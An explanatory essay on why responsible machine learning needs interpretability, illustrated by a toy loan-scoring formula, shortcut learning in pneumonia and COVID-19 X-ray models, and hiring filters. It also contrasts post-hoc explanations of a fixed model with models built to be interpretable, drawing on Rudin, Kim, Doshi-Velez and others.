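# Why responsible use of machine learning needs interpretability, and how explaining a trained model differs from building an interpretable one

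## What is a trained model, and what does it mean to interpret one?

In machine learning, programmers make software by supplying examples and a procedure for learning from them, instead of writing out the rules. Lenders use the resulting programs to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and courts in the United States use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The same approach at a far larger scale produces the language models behind chatbots. People who rely on these programs often cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to change this.

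### From examples to a function

A model takes an input and returns an output. The pieces of information in the input are its *features*. The right answer, if known, is the *label*. For example, a hypothetical lender's model has just two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has adequate income (I) and whether they have low debt (D). The model returns a score, and the lender approves anyone who scores 35 or more.

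| Adequate income (I) | Low debt (D) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | refused |
| yes | no | 30 | refused |
| no | yes | 20 | refused |
| yes | yes | 80 | approved |

The scores are on an arbitrary scale and are not probabilities. The cut-off of 35 is no part of what the model learned, since people choose such thresholds and training does not, according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. With I and D set to 1 for yes and 0 for no, one formula reproduces the table:

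score = 10 + 20 × I + 10 × D + 40 × I × D

The four numbers 10, 20, 10 and 40 are the model's *parameters*. Adequate income alone adds 20 points and low debt alone adds 10, but the two together add 70, because the last term adds 40 points only when both answers are yes. Anyone explaining how much income contributed to the score of 80 has to decide how many of those 40 points to credit to it.

The lender sets the model's parameters by *training* it, not by typing them in. The lender collects past applications and records of who repaid, starts with arbitrary parameters, and measures how far the model's outputs are from the records. This measure of error is the *loss*. For neural networks, Google's glossary describes a cycle of two passes: a forward pass, in which the system makes predictions for a batch of examples and adds up the loss, and a backward pass, in which it adjusts the parameters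 to reduce the loss. To decide which way to adjust them, the system computes a *gradient*, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. If raising the 40 would raise the loss, the system lowers the 40 a little. The cycle repeats until the loss more or less stops falling.

A model may fit its training examples well and still fail on new ones, so developers test it on examples held back from training. In the usual method, described in lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, they choose the parameters using one part of the data, then average the loss over the other part, which they leave untouched until training ends. For yes-or-no answers, people more often report *accuracy*, the share of predictions that are correct. A model with 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80%. Developers can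 compute either figure from the predictions and labels alone, without looking at the model's formula.

Training produces a function that no person wrote by hand. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that yields a prediction from an input, given parameters already determined by earlier data. Newton's law of gravity, with its one measured constant, is also a model in this sense, and the paper takes it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size. This is a useful corrective to talk of mysterious algorithms, though the difference in size matters a great deal. Physicists could give reasons for the form of Newton's law, whereas machine learning developers pick a form flexible enough to fit almost anything and let the data determine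 the rest. The only explanation for a parameter's value may therefore be that it lowered the loss. Once training ends and the parameters no longer change, the result is a *fixed model*.

### Neural networks and language models

Most worry about models that people cannot follow concerns *neural networks*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of connected processing nodes, or neurons, with a weight on every connection. The weights make up most of the network's parameters. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. In an example from Google's glossary, three features and three weights give a neuron a raw value of −2.0. The neuron then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and passes the result, 0.12,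 to the next layer. That 0.12 is an *activation*, a number computed inside the network for one input. In a fixed model, the weights are the same for every applicant or photograph, while the activations differ each time.

In an image model, early layers might respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. These roles emerge as training lowers the loss. Because no engineer assigns them, anyone who wants to know what a given neuron does has to investigate.

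The *logit* is the last layer's raw output, before it is converted into a probability. For a yes-or-no question, the sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 into a probability of 50%, and a logit of −2.0 into about 12%.

Training uses gradients to measure how the loss changes with a parameter. Once the model is fixed, a researcher can also use them to measure how the output changes with a feature. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains that an input matters if a small change in it causes a big change in the output. Suppose that I in the loan formula could take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient of the score with respect to income would then be 20 + 40 × D, which is 20 for an applicant with high debt and 60 for an applicant with low debt, so even in a model this small, income is not equally important for every applicant.

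A *large language model* is a neural network that works on text. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network then returns a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a score for how well that token would fit next. To turn the logits into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, the first would have a probability of about 88%. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

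Developers train these models in stages. In *pre-training*, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In *post-training*, developers refine the model's parameters with more specialised data and with rewards for desirable outputs. A *post-training explanation*, which many researchers call a post-hoc explanation, is an account of a model produced after all training is over. Despite its name, it is not part of the post-training stage, and it does not change the model's parameters.

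### What "interpretability" means

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". They based this on a dictionary entry and concede that explanation has no formal definition. Under their definition, interpretability depends on the reader. A clinician at the bedside has to grasp an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be able to spend days on one. They also suspect that experts will sometimes prefer a larger model that confirms what they already know to a smaller one that is harder to understand.

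Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already complained that the term "holds no agreed upon meaning", even though researchers kept calling their models interpretable. A model might count as transparent because a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because mathematicians understand the training procedure. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A linear model, which only adds up weighted features, has a well-understood training procedure, but if it has thousands of features, nobody can hold the whole model in mind. Lipton asked that anyone who calls a model interpretable first define the term.

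Definitions of interpretability still differ. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists several competing ones, including the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's decisions. A clerk who has memorised the four rows of the loan table can predict every decision without knowing what produces the 80. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure with knowledge of the field. By their standard, the loan formula is already interpretable, but it becomes explainable only when someone who knows lending can account for the extra 40 points.

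Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that an all-purpose definition of interpretability is impossible, because what makes a model understandable varies by domain. That seems right, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition is loose enough to still work, provided that anyone who calls a model interpretable specifies who is supposed to understand what.

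### One decision or the whole model

Explanations of a model differ in scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim call an explanation *local* if it gives the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of one loan application, and *global* if it gives the patterns that hold in general. They expect people to want a local explanation when they need a justification for one decision, and a global one when they are looking for bias or trying to learn some science.

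In the loan model, a local explanation for one applicant may reveal little about others. An applicant with adequate income and high debt scores 30, and a truthful local explanation would be that debt is the obstacle, since low debt would raise the score to 80. But for an applicant with inadequate income and high debt, low debt would raise the score only from 10 to 20, and the lender would still refuse the loan. A global explanation, that the lender approves only applicants with both adequate income and low debt, covers both cases. It is easy to give here because the entire model fits in a table with four rows. With twenty yes-or-no features, the table would have more than a million rows.

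A model can be long even when the part that explains one person's result is short. Rudin describes a lending model that is a list of alternative grounds for refusal, such as "at least 4 bad past trades", or a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. The list could have hundreds of entries, but the lender would need to show a refused applicant only one that applied. That entry would be a complete reason for the refusal, though the applicant would still know very little about the model.

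### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation can also sound right but be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often treated as one. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the lender's staff tell a refused applicant that the model marks down people under 25. If young applicants tend to have low incomes, the claim will fit many of the refusals, and the staff may believe it. But it is false, because the model has no information about age.

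Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. An explanation that made no sense would at least make the judge suspicious. Lipton points to a human parallel in hiring and college admissions, where decision-makers have said they chose people for virtues such as leadership or originality, but journalists and social scientists have often found racial or gender discrimination behind those choices.

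People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the model well enough to check, they would not need the explanation. Even if users do better with explanations than without, that does not show the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for a model's output. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever the model is wrong. Users would come to trust the output when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted words had played no special part in producing the output.

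Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two diverge. The practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, on a given model or range of inputs.

### Two kinds of black box

A *black box* is a model whose workings people cannot follow, which Rudin notes can be because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. If a complicated model is open to inspection, outsiders know its input variables and its form, and can try to analyse it piece by piece. With a secret model, however simple, they may be unable even to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Rudin has evidence that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret but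 not complicated, although its calculation requires more than 130 pieces of information about a person. Secrecy can also lead to complexity, because a rival could reconstruct a very simple model from its outputs, which gives an owner who wants to protect it a reason to make it more complicated than necessary.

If the invented lender published its formula, its loan model would no longer be a black box. Publication helps much less with a large language model. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, so the weights are no longer secret, but the models are just as complex as before.

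*Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes two ways to deal with a model's complexity. Developers can constrain the model's form or training so that people can follow how it reaches its output, which makes it *interpretable by design*. Or they can leave a trained model unchanged and inspect it to produce a post-training explanation.

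## Why is good test performance not enough to use a model responsibly?

Developers usually show that a model works by reporting its accuracy on held-out examples. The argument for also looking at how the model reaches its outputs has four premises:

1. Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they share its peculiarities.
2. The loss covers only part of what people want from a model. Safety, fairness and agreement with expert knowledge are mostly missing from it.
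3. A model can therefore score well for reasons that people would reject if they knew about them.
4. More testing will not reliably uncover those reasons, because testers have to know what to test for.

If all four are true, anyone who uses a model for serious decisions needs to know something about why it makes its predictions, as well as its test score. There is good evidence for the first three, and a critic of interpretability can accept them. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

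### What the loss leaves out

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to *incompleteness*, a gap in the formal statement of the problem. The invented lender's loss function measured only how far the scores were from the repayment records. If the lender also wants to be fair but cannot list in advance everything that would be unfair, the loss function does not measure fairness. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an estimate of a missile's position and reason about it, but they cannot do that for a requirement nobody has written down.

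Incompleteness takes several forms. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so nobody can test its safety fully. Some biases come to light only after training, when someone notices an unintended pattern. The objective may also be a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case. In science the goal is knowledge, which nobody knows how to write as a loss. In the tutorial *Interpretability*, Kim (2021) warns that more data or a cleverer algorithm will not solve this kind of problem. Both would only help a developer reach a lower value of the same incomplete loss.

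Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems do not need to explain their decisions, and they give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples that run without explanations. A system can do without them if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if the problem is so well studied and the system so thoroughly validated in real use that people trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance must belong to the second group, so high stakes alone do not create a need for interpretability.

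Been Kim, who was at Google Brain when she gave several of the talks and interviews cited here, says in *Interpretability beyond feature attribution* that using machine learning responsibly means ensuring that "our values are aligned" and "our knowledge is reflected". Both conditions concern a model's reasons, so a model could score very well on a test and still fail either one. The 2021 tutorial limits the second condition to reflecting human knowledge "when appropriate", which seems necessary. A doctor who uses a model to diagnose cancer will want it to respond to the signs that doctors look for, but a scientist hoping for a discovery would not want a model that could only reproduce what is already known.

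### The pneumonia model that learned asthma was a good sign

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. *AUC*, the area under the curve, is here the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

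The project chose logistic regression anyway. Another method, which produces readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but those the team asked thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other people with pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

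The records therefore showed how asthmatic patients fare with intensive care, but the project required predicting how they would fare without it. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the difference, because hospitals had treated them in the same way. A model would have gained accuracy by counting asthma as protective. If doctors had used that model to decide whom to admit, it would have recommended withholding the care that had made its low-risk predictions accurate.

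Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers a model with this pattern good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The test score would be the same for both uses.

The evidence that the neural networks learned the asthma rule is indirect. The team inferred it from the less accurate rule-based method, which had learned the rule. They knew of ways to fix the problem, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but rejected the networks because there might be other patterns of this kind that they couldn't see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them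 home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. This makes the original team's caution look reasonable. A readable model can show a strange pattern but not whether it comes from biology or from hospital routine. To work that out, the researchers needed people who knew how hospitals treat patients.

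### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Unlike the asthma pattern, a *shortcut* may have nothing to do with the patients' health. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

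Much of the higher score came from telling the two training sources apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of the images without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the images show, gives an AUC of 0.861. This ranking can't distinguish between images from the same source, and the network did much worse within each source, with an AUC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

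Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in disease rates was responsible. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and varied the share of patients from each hospital who had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
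| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Across the five models, the Indiana score falls each time the ordinary test score rises. The Indiana scores are rough, because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia, and the small differences between neighbouring rows could be chance. But a developer choosing by ordinary test score would have picked the model with the lowest Indiana score.

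A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when images of the disease were scarce and several teams took their positive examples from one source and their negative examples from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 images from the NIH. The models did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

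To find out what the models were using, the researchers made maps of the pixels that most influenced the output. The maps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the negative image's logit for COVID-19 rose by 13.85, enough to raise a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This is strong evidence that the models used the markers, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the result, although the 13.85 figure comes from a single pair of images.

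These models probably harmed few patients, if any. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one model had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether the hospitals used it for anything except research.

Testing at a new hospital exposed both of these failures and is better than testing on more images from the same source, but it can still miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a model could use either of these misleading cues and still do well there.

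Chest drains are an example of a shortcut that might survive such a test. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that models get worse at detecting collapsed lungs when researchers exclude images with drains. Because drains are a common treatment, the shortcut could work at many hospitals. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model might miss a collapsed lung in someone who has just arrived at an emergency department and has no drain yet, which is when a diagnosis would be most useful.

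### Hiring filters and the wrong stand-in

A rule that anyone can read may also reject people for bad reasons if nobody checks it against its purpose. For *Hidden Workers*, Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 8,000 people who were out of work or wanted more work, and more than 2,250 executives, in the United States, Britain and Germany. Many employers use software to rank or discard applications before a recruiter reads them. Among employers who did this, 48% filtered out applicants for middle-skills jobs who had been out of work for more than six months.

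Employers told the researchers that people with recent experience are more likely to have good skills. That may be true on average, but the filter has no information about why someone stopped working. It discards people who had a difficult pregnancy, cared for a sick spouse, or moved because of a partner's military posting. Of the employers using the software, 94% said their process screened out people who could do middle-skills jobs successfully, and 88% said the same of high-skills jobs. These figures include everyone who answered "sometimes", so they show that the problem is widespread but not how many applicants it affects.

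This case is weaker evidence for interpretability than the medical ones, because employers set these criteria themselves and could have read them at any time. It is mainly an example of a mismatched objective, since a filter can detect gaps in employment perfectly and still be bad at finding workers. Machine learning could make the mistake harder to notice. A model trained to imitate an employer's past screening decisions would probably learn to penalise gaps, and this would raise its test score because the held-out decisions would follow the same policy.

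### What fairness metrics miss

If the loss leaves out fairness, developers can measure it separately. Fairness metrics compare a model's results across groups, such as the shares of men and women it selects. Madsen and colleagues consider these metrics vital, but point out that they measure only known attributes. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 20 of each have a gap in their employment. The software rejects everyone with a gap and selects half of the rest, 40 men and 40 women. A metric that compares the sexes shows no difference. The selection rate is 0% for people with gaps and 50% for everyone else, but nobody will calculate those rates unless they already suspect that gaps matter.

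Some real hiring criteria are so odd that nobody would think to check for them, and a list of legally protected attributes would not include them. Madsen and colleagues cite Fuller's findings about a hospital that accepted only people with programming experience for a job entering patient data, and an employer that rejected applicants for a clerk's position if they did not mention floor-buffing.

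Even obvious attributes such as race and disability can be hard to measure, because most of the world heavily regulates collecting and using such data. An explanation may reveal a problem without that data, but only if the explanation is faithful. If it shows that "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" was important to a hiring recommendation, a reviewer has grounds to suspect bias, even if the employer never recorded anyone's gender.

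Metrics can also detect problems that explanations miss, so the two are more useful together than either is alone. Kim and Doshi-Velez note that monitoring can pick up small disparities in loan decisions that add up over time, which someone examining individual decisions might overlook. And when an explanation suggests a problem, people can use a metric to measure how much damage the model is doing.

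### The case for relying on tests

Some philosophers think testing is mostly enough for using a model responsibly. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), compares opaque models with drugs. Doctors have long prescribed some drugs without knowing how they work, because experience and trials showed that they worked. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination, which they can often pursue in other ways. On this view, someone worried that a model is unsafe or unfair should test it for safety or fairness, and need not understand it.

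Interpretability researchers Kim and Doshi-Velez write that if people can quantify a goal, they can measure how well a system meets it. For example, they can count a self-driving car's near misses during test drives, or compare experts' performance with and without an AI system. They can also keep monitoring the system after release. None of this requires anyone to understand the model, or its owner to reveal trade secrets. Developers can sometimes also guarantee a property by design, such as that a higher income will always raise a credit score if nothing else changes.

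Krishnan seems right that interpretability is mostly a means to other ends. Doshi-Velez and Kim say much the same when they recommend it for checking aims that nobody has managed to formalise. Kim accepts that once people have formalised an aim, they may no longer need interpretability to check it.

A drug trial is far more demanding than a test on held-out data, so the comparison with drugs helps the critics less than it first appears to. In a trial, doctors give some patients the drug and observe what happens to them, whereas a held-out test only compares predictions with records of what happened under existing practice. For the pneumonia networks, the equivalent of a drug trial would have been to let them influence admissions and count the deaths. The project planned a clinical trial, but the team considered the networks too risky to include. Reading the asthma rule had alerted them to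 the danger before any patient was exposed to it. Better data would also have been hard to get because, as Caruana and colleagues observe, it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect it.

Testers also have to decide what to measure. Kim and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that monitoring may miss a group that nobody expected the system to serve badly, and that it does not show why a problem is occurring. Zech and colleagues found a problem that testers would probably not have thought to test for. One of their networks could distinguish with 100% accuracy between Mount Sinai X-rays taken on portable scanners in the emergency department and those taken on inpatient wards, where pneumonia was more common. The researchers discovered only after looking through the images by hand that the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and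 that the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours.

These replies show that testing leaves gaps, but not that explanations can fill them, since an explanation may be unfaithful to the model. In the COVID-19 study, the maps suggested that the markers mattered, but the researchers relied on the swapping experiment to confirm it. London and Krishnan's position is most convincing for systems whose results people can observe quickly and whose mistakes do little harm. It is much less convincing for deciding which pneumonia patients to send home.

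### How much understanding is enough

People need to understand a model's reasons well enough to use it safely, but they don't need to understand everything about them. In the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim compares a model to a chainsaw. She does not fully understand how a chainsaw works, but its manual lists what to be careful of, and she would rather use it than spend five hours with a handsaw that is easier to understand.

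The chainsaw analogy is incomplete because manufacturers already know how chainsaws injure people, whereas someone has to discover a trained model's dangers before writing a manual for it. A manual for the pneumonia model would have to warn that its low-risk predictions for asthmatic patients assume they will receive intensive care, and nobody could have worked that out from the model's AUC.

In a 2021 tutorial, Kim also explains that the goal of interpretability is not to make all models interpretable or to understand every detail of a model, and that it is compatible with building highly complex models. Its goals also go beyond fairness and winning users' trust. Kim thinks helping people to distrust a model is often more important than winning their trust, and told Quanta Magazine that it is easy to fool people into trusting something. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it makes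 doctors stop using a bad model.

There are also situations where people may not want interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two, and the tutorial adds a third, when there is a risk that people will game the system. If applicants knew that a hiring filter looked for a certain phrase, they could add it to their CVs without becoming better at the job.

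## What is the difference between explaining a fixed model and building an interpretable one?

A lender that wants to know how its model scores applicants can study that model or train another that is easier to read. Either approach may produce the same short formula, but the lender uses the formula to make decisions only if it switches to the new model. Otherwise, the formula just describes how the old model scores applicants.

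### Two definitions

In post-training explanation, the model f is already trained and its parameters stay fixed. Someone applies a procedure E to the model, and usually to one input x, and the result E(f, x) is the explanation. Kim (2021), in *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, states the task as "Given a fixed model, find the evidence of prediction." In an example from Kim's earlier slides, f is a network that has labelled a photograph x as a cash machine, and E(f, x) might be a map of the pixels that most influenced the label. A global explanation needs no particular x. The person explaining may run f thousands of times, compute gradients, or overwrite an activation to see what happens, but f is the same afterwards.

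Developers who build a model to be interpretable put the requirement into training. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general form as an optimisation problem:

minimise (average loss of f) + C × (interpretability penalty of f), subject to an interpretability constraint on f

The constraint is a rule the model must obey. In an example from *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, every coefficient has to be a whole number from −10 to 10 and only a few may differ from zero, so that a person could work out a score by hand. The penalty is a number that grows as the model becomes harder to read, and C sets how much accuracy the developers would give up to reduce it. Rudin and colleagues warn that a model built this way may still not be readable enough to use. They call a model fully interpretable if people can understand its whole calculation, and partially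 interpretable if people can understand only some of it.

In the loan model, a penalty may only shrink a term that a constraint would remove. The hardest term to read is 40 × I × D, the bonus for having both adequate income and low debt. Suppose the lender trains on one applicant of each kind, the records match the four scores exactly, the loss is the mean squared error, and the penalty is the size of the coefficient on I × D. With C = 0, training returns the original formula. With C = 2, it returns 6 + 28 × I + 18 × D + 24 × I × D, where the joint term is smaller but still present. The term disappears only when C reaches 5, which leaves 40 × I + 30 × D. A constraint that forbids the joint term gives that formula directly. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes the general point that penalties encourage the properties developers want without guaranteeing them.

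The two approaches also carry different risks. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish *predictive accuracy*, which is how well a model captures the patterns in the data, from *descriptive accuracy*, which is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. Explaining a fixed model cannot change its predictive accuracy, but the explanation may be wrong. Constraining a model makes it easier to explain correctly, but may change its predictive accuracy.

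### One formula in two roles

The formula g = 40 × I + 30 × D is the best additive fit to the lender's four scores. It has the smallest mean squared error of any formula that gives separate points for income and debt and nothing extra for the combination.

| Adequate income (I) | Low debt (D) | Lender's model | Outcome | g | Outcome under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | refused | 0 | refused |
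| yes | no | 30 | refused | 40 | approved |
| no | yes | 20 | refused | 30 | refused |
| yes | yes | 80 | approved | 70 | approved |

It is off by exactly 10 points for every applicant. No additive formula can be closer to all four scores at once. The lender's model adds 40 points for the combination and an additive formula adds none, so the sizes of the four errors must total at least 40, an average of at least 10 per applicant.

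Suppose the lender keeps its model and uses g as a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates a complicated one to explain it. An applicant with adequate income and high debt scores 40 under g, which is enough to pass, but scored 30 in the real model and was refused. The surrogate also understates the benefit of low debt, which would add 30 points under g but 50 in the real model.

If the lender replaces the old model with g, the same formula describes exactly how decisions are made. An applicant's 40 points for income are now part of the actual score. But the lender now approves people with adequate income and high debt, who may not repay. In Murdoch and colleagues' terms, the lender has removed descriptive error but may have added predictive error. Rudin thinks such a swap reduces accuracy much less often than people assume, a question that a later section takes up.

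Fitting a surrogate and training an interpretable model can be the same calculation. Both search a class of readable formulas for the closest fit, one to the old model's outputs and the other to the repayment records. The difference is that the interpretable model decides the application, while the surrogate only approximates the model that does. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, stresses that to contest a decision, a person has to find a specific point of disagreement in the reasoning behind it. If an applicant persuades the lender that the surrogate's 30 points for low debt are too few, the model that refused them is unaffected.

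### Must explanations of black boxes be wrong?

Rudin thinks this kind of trouble is unavoidable, and writes that "Explanations must be wrong." Researchers usually explain a black box with a second, readable model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour. If the second model were completely faithful, it would equal the first, so the first would have been interpretable all along and nobody would need the black box. Any readable explanation of a true black box must therefore differ from it for some inputs, and Rudin adds that users can't tell which ones. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and people who don't know whether they are in that 10% have no good grounds to trust the explanation or the model.

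If a function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves this by contradiction. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model would have a program shorter than its shortest one. The proof is sound, but program length is only a rough stand-in for what people find readable, and a disagreement on one input in a billion would be enough to satisfy the theorem. Rao also shows that an explanation meant for only one region of inputs can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate there.

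The weakest part of the argument is its starting definition, because many explanations are not second models. "With low debt, this applicant would have scored 80 instead of 30" is true of the lender's model, though it is partial because it implies nothing about other applicants. Kim and colleagues accept in a 2017 paper that an interpretation "need not be perfect" and may leave some of a model's behaviour unexplained. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that local explanations can expose details that global ones miss, so the two may complement each other.

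An explanation can even be exact for every input, if it answers a coarser question than the model does. The rule that the lender approves only people with both adequate income and low debt is right for all four kinds of applicant, although it leaves out the scores. Rudin could answer that the lender should then replace the model with the rule, and for this lender that seems right. That answer is not much help with a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object, where people may find a true and useful rule about one kind and nothing comparable for the rest.

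Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, go further and defend explanations that do not match the model's reasoning at all. They point out that scientists learn from idealisations that are literally false, and that people rely on human experts whose explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements. This reply seems weaker, because scientists generally know what an idealisation leaves out, while the user of a black box often does not. One of the paper's own examples shows the danger. A manager rejects a proposal and cites the budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money may justify the decision, but the manager will still say no if someone finds the money. A loan applicant who acts on an unfaithful explanation could likewise fix the stated problem and still be rejected.

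Partial explanations can also be true and nearly useless. Rudin shows *saliency maps*, pixel maps like those in the COVID-19 study, for one photograph of a dog. The map for "Siberian husky" looks much the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both may correctly show where the network gets its information, but neither shows why it would choose one label over the other.

Rudin is more concerned about explanations that reproduce a model's outputs using a different calculation. The news organisation ProPublica, which could not see the formula behind COMPAS, fitted a linear surrogate of it that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears not to be linear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can imitate a model that does not. The surrogate did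 not settle whether COMPAS depends on race, which Rudin and colleagues still describe as unclear. Rudin proposes calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

That remedy fits the argument's real target, which is a surrogate offered as a full account of a model. The argument shows only that narrower explanations are incomplete. They may still be false, but finding out requires the tests of faithfulness discussed later, because a definition can't settle the question.

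### Why people take a model as fixed

Someone who accepts all of Rudin's criticisms may still have only a finished model to work with, and often that model is already in use. Kim and colleagues describe the same two options, using only interpretable models or explaining a finished one, and note that the first may be burdensome for people who already have a model that performs well. They designed their method, which a later section explains, to work without retraining or modifying the model.

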